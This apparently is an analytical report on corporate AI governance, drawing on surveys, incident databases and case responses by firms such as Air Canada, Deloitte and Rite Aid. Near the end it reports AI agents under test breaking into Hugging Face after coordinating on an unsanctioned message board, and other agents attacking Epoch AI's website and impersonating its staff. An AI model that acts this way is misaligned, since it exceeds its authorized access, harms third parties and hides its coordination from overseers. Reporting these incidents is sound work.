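Some of that influence came from law. The 2024 Colorado act used both documents as standards for a reasonable program. According to IRMI, it also gave companies that followed them a possible defense if they found and fixed a violation themselves. GLACIS notes that the defense disappeared with the repeal. Goodwin still expects companies to use such frameworks to show reasonable care if they are sued. That is plausible, but a possible advantage in court is a weaker incentive than one written into a statute.

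Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company they audit hires them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to commission yearly pollution audits. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its auditor, and auditors reported many plants as just under the legal limit when their emissions were well above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. Certifiers of AI management systems work under something closer to the usual system, but national accreditation bodies supervise many of them. Auditors under Gujarat's usual system had little such supervision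 in practice.

Target's breach shows that a security certificate can mean little even when companies have strong reasons to get one. Since 2004, the payment card companies have required every shop that takes their cards to meet a common security standard. The standard probably raised security at many shops, though nobody can count any breaches it prevented. Target still hadn't created the post of CISO when an assessor certified it as compliant in September 2013, about two months before hackers installed their software on its tills.

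The card standard reached almost every retailer, large or small, because a shop that couldn't take cards would lose its customers. AI questionnaires and certificates haven't reached that widely. The AI developers and cloud companies that supply models are in a similar position to the card companies, since a business can't run a chatbot without a model. Some developers' usage policies already require human review of decisions in sensitive areas such as lending or medical care. A developer could also require each business customer to name someone responsible for the system and to report serious failures. That would reach even a retailer whose chatbot no regulator, insurer or customer has asked about. But the four or five companies that run most card payments wrote their standard together, whereas an AI developer that made such demands alone could lose the retailer to a rival that didn't.

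## What ordinary companies have built for AI so far

Most large companies now have a written AI policy, though few laws require one. Far fewer have shown that they can list their AI systems, test them before launch or stop one that goes wrong. Estimates of this gap depend on whom researchers asked, because people who answer surveys about AI governance often work on it, at companies that are ahead of others.

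### Policies are now common

McKinsey, working with Stanford HAI, surveyed business leaders at about 500 organizations outside China. The share of organizations with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. McKinsey also scored each organization's practices from 1 (basic practices developed) to 4 (comprehensive and fully operational), and the average rose from 2.0 to 2.3. At level 2 an organization is building the practices into its work, and at level 3 it has all the necessary ones in place. In North America the average rose only from 2.1 to 2.2.

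Other estimates range from about a third of companies to nearly all. The accounting firm EY (2026) surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at American public companies worth more than $1 billion, and 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). ISACA found a formal, comprehensive policy at 31% of European organizations, although 83% of the professionals it asked believed that staff were using AI, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy*. The word "comprehensive" probably explains part of the difference, and EY left out smaller companies.

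Official British statistics are a better guide to smaller companies, because the government surveys businesses of every size, including those with no special interest in AI. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) covered 4,514 businesses by telephone and online. Of those that handled digital data, 41% used AI, and the share among large businesses was 82%. Among the AI users, 17% had no policy on it. Formal written policies were most common at large businesses, but only 56% of those had one. Many of the others presumably rely on something less formal, such as an email telling staff not to paste customer records into a chatbot.

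Some companies began working on AI governance before they used AI. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, by the IAPP and Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. Of the respondents, 77% said their organization was working on AI governance. The figure was 76% among organizations that expected to start using AI within a year, and 30% among the others that did not use it. An organization that doesn't use AI can hardly have had an AI incident of its own, so this is evidence against the version of the claim in which a company acts only after its own loss.

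This is fairly weak evidence. Most respondents were privacy professionals, so their employers already had somebody to give the work to, and "working on AI governance" could mean one lawyer drafting a page of rules. Incidents also prompt some of the changes. In *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, Nordqvist (2026) describes a September 2026 survey that IBM commissioned. Of the executives who said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders, 40% also reported changing their policy in response.

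### Why the figures disagree

Estimates of how many companies have an AI committee range from 4% to 40%, mostly because researchers asked about different things. The IAPP counted any committee that discusses AI among other topics. IANS, a security research company, and Artico Search, a recruiter, asked 514 chief information security officers (CISOs) about a much narrower body, a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI that was fully in place. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports the results. *Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026) draws mainly on the public documents of 2,972 companies, which were also invited to answer a survey.

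| Source | What counted | Share of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | Any board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* | A committee that deals with AI, alone or among other topics | 39% |
| Hinton, revenue of $10 billion or more | A board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI | 21% |
| Hinton, revenue below $10 billion | The same | 9% |
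| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | An AI ethics committee | 3.8% |

UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity, chose the companies themselves, so a company couldn't drop out by ignoring a questionnaire. They picked mostly large companies in each sector, gave more places to sectors where AI posed greater risks to workers, and reserved about 40% of the list for emerging markets. A language model then read each company's annual reports, policies and web pages, and recorded a practice only where a document clearly described it. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct their entries.

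Of these companies, 44% had an AI strategy, but only 13% said they followed a formal governance framework. For 72%, the documents contained no impact assessment of any kind. This method avoids relying on enthusiasts, but it misses anything companies don't disclose.

Counting what companies disclose in annual reports can miss a lot, as AI model registries show. Only 2.7% of the companies, or about 80, reported having one. Financial firms made up 31% of those, or about 25 of the 192 financial firms in the sample (13%). Yet large American banks have kept inventories of their models for years because examiners ask to see them. An inventory of all models isn't quite the same as an AI registry, but probably more than 13% of large financial firms have a list that includes their AI. They have little reason to mention it in an annual report. The disclosure figures are therefore best read as a minimum,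 and surveys of governance professionals as something near a maximum.

### Who is responsible

Organizations have been moving responsibility for AI from the people who build systems to the people who check them. According to Stanford HAI, the share of organizations that gave risk or compliance staff the main responsibility rose from 13% in 2024 to 19% in 2025, while the share that gave it to data and analytics teams fell from 17% to 13%. Information security remained the most common choice at 21%, and dedicated AI governance staff rose from 14% to 17%. Stanford HAI's summary describes this last change as 17% growth in AI governance roles, but the figures show only who was in charge, not how many people did the work.

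The CISOs in Hinton's article described a different pattern, in which responsibility moves up and away from them as companies grow. At companies with less than $1 billion in revenue, the CISO was the most common owner of AI governance (26%), followed by the chief information officer (20%). Between $1 billion and $10 billion, the most common owner was the chief information officer (38%). At the largest companies, it was a chief AI officer or head of AI (22%). Only 73 CISOs answered for companies of this size, so the margin of error is about nine points.

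These arrangements recreate the conflict of interest that Wood warned about in his ISACA article, because companies usually appoint a chief AI officer, like a chief information officer, to get new systems into use. Either officer may oversee AI conscientiously, but neither is independent of the people who gain when a system launches on time. The smaller companies that leave AI with the CISO may have chosen better, even if they did so only because nobody else was available.

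Between 15% and 19% of the CISOs said no single executive was accountable for AI governance, and the share was similar at companies of every size. In the McKinsey survey, only 5% of organizations said no business function had the main responsibility, down from 9% a year earlier. Both figures could be right, because a company can tell its compliance department to look after AI without making any executive accountable for it.

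Companies are also adding AI security titles faster than dedicated AI security jobs. Among companies with revenue of $10 billion or more, 65% had a head of AI security, but only 18% had one who did nothing else. Among those below $1 billion, 6% had a dedicated head.

### Adding AI to the work of existing teams

Most companies are building their AI risk functions from staff they already have. When the IAPP asked which teams would take on more AI governance work, 57% of respondents named privacy, 55% legal and compliance, 53% security, 52% IT and 40% risk management. The IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* cites an earlier survey in which more than half of those designing an approach to AI governance were building on a privacy program, and more than 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk.

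Using existing staff lowers the fixed cost of managing AI risk, which can otherwise be high enough that doing nothing makes sense. A retailer with a privacy team already employs people who know how to question a vendor, assess a new system and record the answers. Adding a section on AI to their assessment form might take a few days, while hiring an AI specialist might take six months.

But the new work has the same limits as the old, and a privacy assessment could easily approve a chatbot that invents refund terms. These teams also have less time, since ISACA found that privacy teams were shrinking. Of the IAPP's respondents, 64% called their organization's AI governance budget insufficient and 18% were satisfied with it, which is a wide margin even though people tend to want larger budgets.

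Mastercard's AI governance program grew out of its work to comply with the EU's data protection law, according to a case study in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. The company's privacy and data strategy staff worked together on compliance and decided early that AI would need its own framework. In 2022, after almost five years of cooperation, Mastercard combined the two groups into one AI governance program with lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists.

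The team assesses the risks of every department's AI projects. It screens each project, then examines more closely those that use personal information or could affect people, society or the company's reputation. It brings in specialists when needed, such as an intellectual property lawyer for a tool that might copy protected work. Any project that might be high-risk goes to a council of senior leaders, which the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer co-chair. The team and the council then advise the department on how to reduce the risk.

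This closely resembles model risk management in banks, where validators spend most of their effort on the models that could do the most harm. The shared chair also puts an executive responsible for protecting people's data beside one responsible for using it. But the case study describes the team and council as advisers, and doesn't mention any project they stopped. It also describes the review before launch in far more detail than anything afterwards.

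Mastercard's own account mentions no AI failure at the company. It already had the staff because of a law about a different risk, and they extended their work to AI before any AI law required it. Other companies with large compliance departments could do the same. Mastercard is unusual, though, because its business is processing payment data in a heavily regulated industry, and a regional retailer has no such department to extend.

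TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, did more to control the systems themselves. It built a software platform where employees use approved AI models from outside developers, under agreements that protect the company's data. Running the approved models in one place also makes them easy to list. Any employee can join a group that attacks new tools to find weaknesses before TELUS releases them. But the volunteers have no authority to delay a launch, so the arrangement depends on the company's data and trust office acting on what they find.

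### Measured against the parts of a working function

The evidence on the seven parts of a working AI risk function is uneven and sometimes indirect. The monitoring figure comes from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a British government survey of businesses conducted between August and December 2025. The figure covers only security measures, and its base includes businesses still considering AI.

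| Part | Best available evidence |
|---|---|
| Named owner | 15% to 19% of CISOs said no single executive was accountable |
| Inventory | 2.7% of the companies in the disclosure study reported an AI model registry |
| Review before use | 28% reported some kind of impact assessment |
| Power to stop a system | 12% reported a policy that a human oversees AI systems |
| Monitoring | 24% of British businesses using, adopting or considering AI had security measures for its risks |
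| Incident log | 2.3% reported a way for employees to complain about AI |
| Line to the board | 40% reported board or committee oversight |

Companies do best at naming an owner and setting up a line to the board, which only require writing a name or a committee into a document. They do worse on the parts that take continuing work. The disclosure figures understate all of these, but probably understate registries more than boards, since companies like to tell investors about their boards. The real gap between the two is therefore probably smaller than 40% against 2.7%. Even so, 26% of EY's respondents, almost all of whose companies have a policy, admitted they couldn't detect unauthorized AI agents in their own systems, and so couldn't review them or switch them off.

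The inventory is harder to keep when employees build their own agents. In an earlier survey, EY (2025) found that two-thirds of companies allowed this in some form, and only 60% of those had formal company-wide rules for it.

Reviews appear to work when companies do them. According to Neely, 92% of the organizations in EY's 2026 survey that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and the reviews then changed decisions about deployment. EY sells this kind of review, and companies probably review their riskiest systems first, so the figure is weak evidence about AI systems in general. The survey is still the best evidence that some AI risk functions are substantive, because changing launch decisions is one of the things a function with real power should do.

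But *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) also reports that 47% of the decision-makers knew their organization had bypassed its governance process to deploy AI faster. The two findings are compatible, because a launch team has a reason to avoid a review that often changes launches. Whoever runs the review needs enough authority to prevent that.

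Executives' knowledge of AI controls is also weak. EY (2025) asked senior executives to identify the right controls for five AI risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did no better, at 11%. Such questions can be ambiguous, but a bank's validators would fail the supervisors' test of effective challenge if they couldn't match controls to risks. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 71% of roughly 600 directors of American public companies said their own board needed stronger AI skills.

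The accounting firm Grant Thornton found that 78% of nearly 1,000 American business leaders lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days, according to Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*. The 78% includes leaders who were fairly confident, and 90 days is short notice for an audit.

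### Controls follow the company's own losses

Companies focus most on the AI risks that would cost them money directly. In the 2025 McKinsey survey, 71% of organizations were reducing the risk of inaccurate output and 61% were working on cybersecurity. Only 22% were addressing equity and fairness, down from 29% a year earlier.

This matches the earlier prediction that a company will watch a chatbot that issues refunds more closely than software that ranks job applicants. Organizations that don't use AI to make decisions about people have less need to work on fairness, and 30% of respondents considered fairness a relevant risk for them. But at least 8% of organizations recognized the fairness risk and weren't acting on it, compared with about 3% for inaccuracy. A general shortage of money or staff doesn't easily explain the fall in work on fairness, because the share working on inaccuracy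 rose by 16 percentage points in the same year.

Organizations were also behind in addressing the risks of AI agents. Autonomous or unintended actions by AI systems were a relevant risk for 44% of organizations, and 29% were actively reducing that risk.

### Size and sector

Large companies have built much more than small ones. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO compared companies whose market value is at least $50 billion with those below $2 billion.

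| | $50 billion or more | Below $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | 60% | 33% |
| Dedicated AI oversight body | 51% | 30% |
| Dedicated AI governance resources | 47% | 22% |

Some of this difference may come from geography, because 45% of the largest companies are headquartered in North America and half of the smallest are in Asia, where companies may publish less about their governance. But the IAPP's survey found a similar pattern. Its figures imply that about 56% of organizations with revenue below $100 million were working on AI governance in 2024, compared with about 96% of those above $60 billion.

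Fixed costs are a likely reason. An AI risk function that costs $500,000 a year takes 0.5% of revenue at a company with $100 million in sales, but less than 0.002% at one with $30 billion. In the McKinsey survey, 40% of organizations with revenue below $1 billion expected to spend less than $1 million on responsible AI, while 41% of those with at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more.

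Differences between sectors are even wider. In the disclosure study, 34% of communications companies said they followed a formal AI governance framework, as did 27% of IT companies and 24% of financial firms. The figure was 10% for industrial companies and about 3% for energy companies, and most other sectors were below 15%. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO suggest the leading sectors are ahead because they work mainly with data and took up AI sooner. Another explanation is that telecoms companies and banks already had privacy, security or model risk staff whom they could ask to cover AI, as Mastercard and TELUS did. The IT figure is a poor guide to ordinary companies because some IT companies sell AI.

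The smallest businesses have done the least. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that a third of the British businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI had no plans for security measures against its risks. Most British businesses have only a few employees, and one that uses a chatbot to tidy up its emails may reasonably go without such measures. A business of the same size that lets an AI agent answer customers and issue refunds is more worrying, but the survey's 24% figure doesn't separate the two.

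## AI failures at ordinary companies and what they have changed

Most companies with an AI policy wrote it without having had an AI incident, or without having noticed one. In Stanford HAI's survey with McKinsey, 8% of organizations reported an AI incident in 2024, and 8% did in 2025. In the 2025 survey, 87% said they had had no incident and 89% had a responsible-AI policy, so at least 76% had a policy and no incident, though some of these may have had an incident in an earlier year. The figures are still strong evidence against the claim that companies act only after their own losses, but they cover only policies, the least expensive part of a risk function.

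### How often companies report incidents

The survey behind the 8% figure defined an incident narrowly, as an event in which an AI system harmed people's health, disrupted critical infrastructure, violated legal rights or obligations, or damaged property, communities or the environment. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, wrote this definition for governments. A retailer whose chatbot gave a few customers the wrong delivery date would probably report no incidents.

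Other surveys use a lower threshold. In a different McKinsey survey, 51% of respondents reported at least one negative consequence from AI, and 30% named inaccuracy, according to IDM's *McKinsey*, a trade magazine article. The risk consultancy Kroll (2026) asked about security incidents involving AI. Three more surveys come from firms that sell security or data software: Kiteworks (in Petri's *80% of Organizations Reported AI or Cybersecurity Incidents in The Past Year*), DigiCert (in CloudEagle's *78% of Enterprises Have Already Experienced an AI Security Incident*, 2026) and AvePoint (in an article by Enterprise DNA). Business Today's *AI Governance Gap* (2026) describes another.

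| Survey | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI and McKinsey | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | 8% |
| Business Today | A major AI-related security incident in the past year | About 30% |
| McKinsey's other survey | Any negative consequence from using AI | 51% |
| Kroll | A security incident involving AI in the past two years | 76% |
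| DigiCert | An AI-related security incident, or the discovery of a vulnerability | 78% |
| Kiteworks | Any cybersecurity breach, or an AI-related incident, in the past year | 80% |
| AvePoint | A security breach related to AI agents in the past 12 months | 88% |

The two McKinsey figures are the most useful to compare, because the same firm ran both surveys and one result was six times the other. An analyst who corrects a wrong number in an AI summary has seen a negative consequence, but nobody has suffered harm. DigiCert's figure includes companies that found a weakness before anyone exploited it, which is good risk management. Kiteworks' figure would include a company that lost data for reasons unrelated to AI. AvePoint's 88% is hard to believe for companies in general, since only 23% of respondents in McKinsey's broader survey said their organizations were scaling AI agents anywhere.

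The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how closely it looks for them. Kroll found that 89% of organizations with very weak security had had an AI incident, compared with 54% of those with very strong security. McKinsey, by contrast, found that companies that get the most out of AI reported more negative consequences than others. Alexander Sukharevsky of McKinsey told IT Brief UK that these companies are more ambitious and probably use AI in critical work that needs close monitoring. Both findings may be right, since good defenses prevent break-ins while careful monitoring reveals errors. But this makes it hard to use surveys to test whether companies build risk functions only after incidents. A company that sets up an incident log will record its first incident soon afterwards, so its risk function will seem to have come just before the trouble started.

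The trends in the Stanford HAI figures are weaker than they look. Among organizations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. But McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* gives a sample of more than 750 organizations for the earlier survey, and McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) gives about 500 for the latest. The rise was therefore from about 18 organizations to about 20. In 2025, 25% of organizations credited their AI policies with reducing the number of incidents, three times the share that reported having any, so some were probably guessing.

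Public databases count AI incidents from news reports rather than company surveys. The nonprofit-run AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor, which collects news automatically in several languages, recorded 435 in January 2026 alone.

These totals rise partly because journalists write more about AI. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, makes this point about the AI Incident Database, and the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Editors' choices also affect the totals. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 148 entries added to the database between May and July 2026. Many came from a deliberate search of local news in Kosovo, and Atherton warns that such clusters don't show how often a harm occurs.

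Few entries concern ordinary companies. Sixty-four of the 148 were scams, political manipulation or sexual images, in which the user usually meant to deceive or harm someone. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed the 962 incidents in the database by March 2025. In almost 45% of them, the same organization had built and deployed the system, and 68% of those cases involved large technology companies.

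### What companies did after a failure

The best-known AI failure at a deployer is an error by Air Canada's chatbot. In November 2022 the chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after his grandmother's death, that passengers could claim the bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and it refused to pay. An employee admitted the chatbot had used misleading words and promised to correct it. The airline then argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812.

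Reporters who looked for the chatbot that week couldn't find it on the airline's website. Switching off a faulty system is a substantive measure, and a quick one for such cases. But Air Canada hasn't announced a tester, a review or someone responsible for its next chatbot, and the C$812 it was ordered to pay is negligible for an airline with about C$22 billion in yearly revenue.

Deloitte Australia lost more money and changed less, at least in public. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report on the computer system that penalizes job seekers. It had paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for the work. Christopher Rudge, a law academic at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model, and repaid the final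 instalment of its fee. The refund was more than symbolic because it compensated the customer, but it doesn't prevent similar errors in future reports. A substantive measure would be a rule that somebody outside the project team checks every reference before a report leaves the firm.

Law firms have had the same problem for longer. In early 2025 lawyers from Morgan & Morgan, a large American injury firm, cited eight nonexistent cases in a suit against Walmart. A judge fined three lawyers a total of $5,000. The firm emailed its more than 1,000 lawyers to warn that citing invented cases could get them fired, and it added a box to its AI tool that users must tick to acknowledge the tool's limits. The warning may well have made some lawyers more careful, but the box mostly shifts the blame to whoever ticks it.

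In May 2026, the Australian newspapers *The Sydney Morning Herald* and *The Age* removed an opinion article after learning of undisclosed use of Microsoft's Copilot, according to the entry that Atherton lists. Removing one article, like correcting one report, is little evidence of whether the next one will have the same problem.

The most substantive response in this group came from a regulator. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission found that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed, searched or accused customers who had done nothing wrong. In December 2023 the Commission banned Rite Aid from using the technology for security for five years, and required a program of testing and monitoring if the chain resumed using it. Rite Aid had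 already stopped using the system, and it closed its last stores in 2025, so there is no way to know how well the program would have worked.

| Organization | What happened next | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Paid C$812; the chatbot disappeared from its website | Substantive, for one system |
| Deloitte Australia | Corrected the report, disclosed the AI use, repaid part of the fee | Repair only |
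| Morgan & Morgan | Warned its lawyers, added a box to tick | Mostly symbolic |
| *The Sydney Morning Herald* and *The Age* | Removed the article | Repair only |
| Rite Aid | Five-year ban, with testing required before any return | Substantive, under compulsion |

Detroit police fit the same pattern as Rite Aid. After three false arrests and a lawsuit, a 2024 settlement barred officers from arresting anyone based only on a facial recognition match. Richards and colleagues note that the police defended the technology's benefits as they announced the safeguards.

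Physical accidents seem to produce faster responses. On November 9, 2026, the day a trial of a self-driving bus began in Toyooka, Japan, the bus swerved to avoid a large vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt. The city suspended the service that day until it could establish the cause, according to a notice that the AI Incident Database reproduces. A city isn't a company, but this one had the power to stop the system and used it. The decision was easier than it would be for a chatbot that gives customers the wrong refund terms, because the damage was physical and obvious.

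These cases offer little evidence that companies learn from their rivals' failures. A judge fined two New York lawyers in 2023 after they became notorious for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Yet Atherton's database includes an emergency bankruptcy motion with AI-generated errors that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the richest American law firms, reportedly filed in April 2026. It also includes a KPMG report with allegedly invented citations, which it dates to October 28, 2025, about three weeks after Deloitte's refund made headlines. KPMG may have finished most of the work before then, and the database can't list the firms that did tighten their checks. Still, the first failures were widely known in consulting and law, so these fields are a fair place to look for the effect of a peer's breach on other companies' controls.

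### What researchers have measured after an AI incident

Bana and colleagues measured hiring after data breaches, but no published study appears to have measured whether companies hire more risk staff after an AI incident. The closest research examines companies' statements rather than their hiring.

Richards and colleagues examined official responses to AI incidents. Editors of the AI Incident Database had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents as responses, but only five were official statements that the developer or deployer had volunteered. In those five, the companies promised to learn but didn't say what they had learned or what they would change. The researchers found no responses in cases where a business had deployed somebody else's language model, which is the usual position of an ordinary company. This doesn't prove that those businesses did nothing, since a company that quietly fixes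 its chatbot has no reason to issue a statement.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) sorts real responses to AI failures into categories, from investigations and access controls to denials. It also reports how well two sets of labels agreed on 300 items per category. One set contained 50 examples of an incident investigation and only 13 of a change in board structure or oversight. Several categories have exactly 50 examples, probably the maximum, so board changes seem to be rare. That would match the evidence on data breaches, after which few boards gained a director with a computing degree.

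Securities filings are another possible source of evidence. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 incidents to company filings and recorded whether each company had disclosed that type of risk when the incident began, and whether it did so in its next filing. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after study of AI incidents. But more companies warn investors about AI every year, so a company that adds a warning after an incident might have added it anyway. The paper also cites research by Chincholikar and Chawla, who found that companies rarely mention specific AI incidents in later filings. These disclosures are also a symbolic measure, since lawyers can write them without talking to the staff who run the AI system.

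The benefit of monitoring AI after launch is largely unmeasured. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), an analysis of 1,123 incidents, notes that earlier research offered no quantitative evidence on whether internal monitoring improves compliance.

A researcher could study hiring after AI incidents by matching deployers in the AI Incident Database to job advertisements, as Bana and colleagues did with breached companies. The hard part would be finding enough ordinary companies, because the average rise after a data breach was small and an effect of that size would be undetectable in a sample of 50.

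### Warnings without a loss

A company can also learn that a danger has grown even when nobody has been harmed. Suppose it thinks its yearly chance of an incident is probably 1%, but sees a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is 10%. Its overall estimate is 1.9%, below the 5% at which the risk function in the earlier example pays for itself. An incident at the company would raise the estimate to 5.7%, because incidents are ten times as likely in the 10% case as in the 1% case. A warning would raise it to 5% if the warning were about seven times as likely in the 10% case. If the warning were only twice as likely, perhaps because the firm issuing it also gains publicity, the estimate would rise to 2.6%.

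In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. The model had, by itself, found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Anthropic gave access to a small group of firms, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, to use for defense. The announcement was good publicity, but it was also a more credible warning than most, because Anthropic gave up sales and other people could check the flaw.

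Banks and their supervisors reacted within days. Hitachi Research Institute's *AI's Impact on Risk Management* reports that the Bank of England stepped up its testing of AI risks and that German banks held urgent consultations with regulators and security experts. So a warning can lead firms to act without a loss, at least in banking. Mythos resembles the OCC's near misses in this respect, since a supervisor passed the warning to many firms at once.

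It is less clear that the reaction to Mythos led companies to build AI risk functions. Mythos made attacks on software more dangerous for companies whether or not they use AI. The natural response is to fix software faster, which is the security department's job. A bank could do that well and still have nobody testing its customer chatbot. By June, American examiners were asking banks about shutting down AI systems, but no public account links those questions to Mythos.

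The year 2000 problem is an older case of heavy spending before a loss. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that American companies and governments spent roughly $100 billion fixing them. But everyone knew when the fault would occur, bank examiners checked every bank's preparations, and listed companies had to describe theirs to investors. Companies don't know when an AI failure might happen, and most have no examiner.

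In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies share and download AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called the incident a warning shot.

There is no good evidence yet that the break-in changed anything at ordinary companies. The most visible consequence was California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November. American regulators were still questioning banks about their control of AI in October, but they had started before the attack. In its September survey, IBM asked executives what their companies did after their own AI incidents reached senior leaders, not after incidents at other companies.

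The break-in is relevant to ordinary companies that run their own agents, not only to AI laboratories, because OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents and has far more expertise than a retailer. Specialists have struggled too. In late October, agents being evaluated by Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI safety, tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organization, and impersonated its staff. Epoch published a report on the incident within weeks. The organization is one of the few victims so far with both the knowledge to recognize such an attack and a reason to publicize it.

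### AI failures compared with data breaches and bank losses

AI failures share some traits, but not others, with the losses that led companies to create the jobs of security chief and chief risk officer. The history of those jobs is a better guide to AI where the two are alike.

| Trait | Data breaches | Bank losses | AI failures at deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Hidden at first, but stolen data often surfaces | Show up in the accounts | A plausible wrong answer may never come to light |
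| Duty to report | Broad, if personal data is involved | Regular reports to investors and supervisors | Little general duty; EU rules for high-risk uses start in December 2027 |
| Clear blame | Mostly the company that held the data | The bank | Disputed among developer, vendor, deployer and employee |
| Cost to the company | Usually modest, occasionally enormous | Can destroy the bank | Usually small so far |
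| Shared supplier | Sometimes | Uncommon, though banks hold similar assets | Common |

Data breaches are a poor guide to AI failures because AI failures are harder to notice. When thieves use stolen card numbers, banks notice the fraud. When a language model invents a refund policy, the answer reads like a correct one, and a customer who believes it may not ask for the money. The Deloitte and law firm failures came to light because an academic or an opposing lawyer had a reason to check, but most AI output has no such reader. Companies will therefore have fewer known failures to react to than they had with breaches, even if AI failures are more common.

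Since December 2023, American securities rules have required listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (Block, 2025) uses these disclosures to study share prices, much as Bana and colleagues used breach notices to study hiring. No equivalent rule covers AI incidents that involve no security breach, though *Whose Risks Count?* mentions a proposal to add AI incidents to the form used for cybersecurity disclosures.

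Older laws sometimes cover AI incidents. In September 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York learned that a radiology research project had used patient data without authorization, reportedly in AI tools. It notified patients, as American health-privacy law generally requires after a breach. The record of data breaches is a decent guide to AI failures that leak data, but a poor guide to other AI failures.

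It is only partly clear who is to blame when a company's AI fails. The courts are making it clearer, since they tend to hold the deployer liable, according to the article in American Banker, while vendors' contracts cap what a customer can recover at 12 months of fees. A retailer that pays $60,000 a year for its chatbot and suffers a $20 million incident would recover at most 0.3% of its loss from the vendor. A deployer that knows about this cap should be as attentive to risk as a company that holds card numbers.

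But managers can blame somebody else, and many do. Richards and colleagues describe how the publisher of *Sports Illustrated* blamed an outside supplier when reporters accused the magazine of running AI-generated articles. In another case, the developer of a sepsis prediction tool pointed out that hospitals could adjust it themselves. A company that thinks its vendor was at fault may change vendors instead of building a risk function, just as banks may have blamed Russia for their losses in 1998.

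The cost to the company varies most with what the AI system does. Some AI failures look just like bank losses. Hitachi Research Institute cites Unity, a software company whose ad-targeting tool learned from bad data in 2022. Unity lost a reported $110 million and 37% of its market value. The banking record is a fairly good guide for AI that sets prices, grants loans or moves money, because the company bears the loss and it soon appears in the accounts.

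When AI fails in other uses, the company pays little, as Air Canada did. The people Rite Aid's staff wrongly accused bore most of the harm. Companies may pay more in future because lawsuits over generative AI are increasing in the United States. They grew nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to a Gallagher Re and MIT report cited in the American Banker article, though from a low base.

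Estimates of how much AI incidents damage share prices are based on too little data to settle the question. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found that five American financial firms lost an average of 21% of their value shortly after an AI incident, compared with 0.76% for the cyberattack victims that Kamiya and colleagues studied. With only five firms, one collapse could account for nearly all of that loss. For example, if one firm fell 90% and the other four fell 4% each, the average would be about 21%.

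Shared suppliers are the trait most likely to make AI failures different from breaches. Many breaches result from one company's own mistakes, while many AI failures start in a product that thousands of companies use. Atherton's list includes false quotations that CoCounsel, a legal assistant from the publisher of Westlaw, reportedly generated for a court filing. It also includes a lawsuit alleging that Eightfold's hiring software secretly scored job applicants for employers. Law firms and employers that have never had a problem themselves still have reason to worry about such cases.

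In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks on the same morning. An update to a widely used AI model could spread a fault as quickly, though a subtle fault would not cause a crash and might go unnoticed for weeks. The nuclear industry's response to Three Mile Island is a better guide to how companies would react to such a shared failure than the hiring that followed individual breaches.
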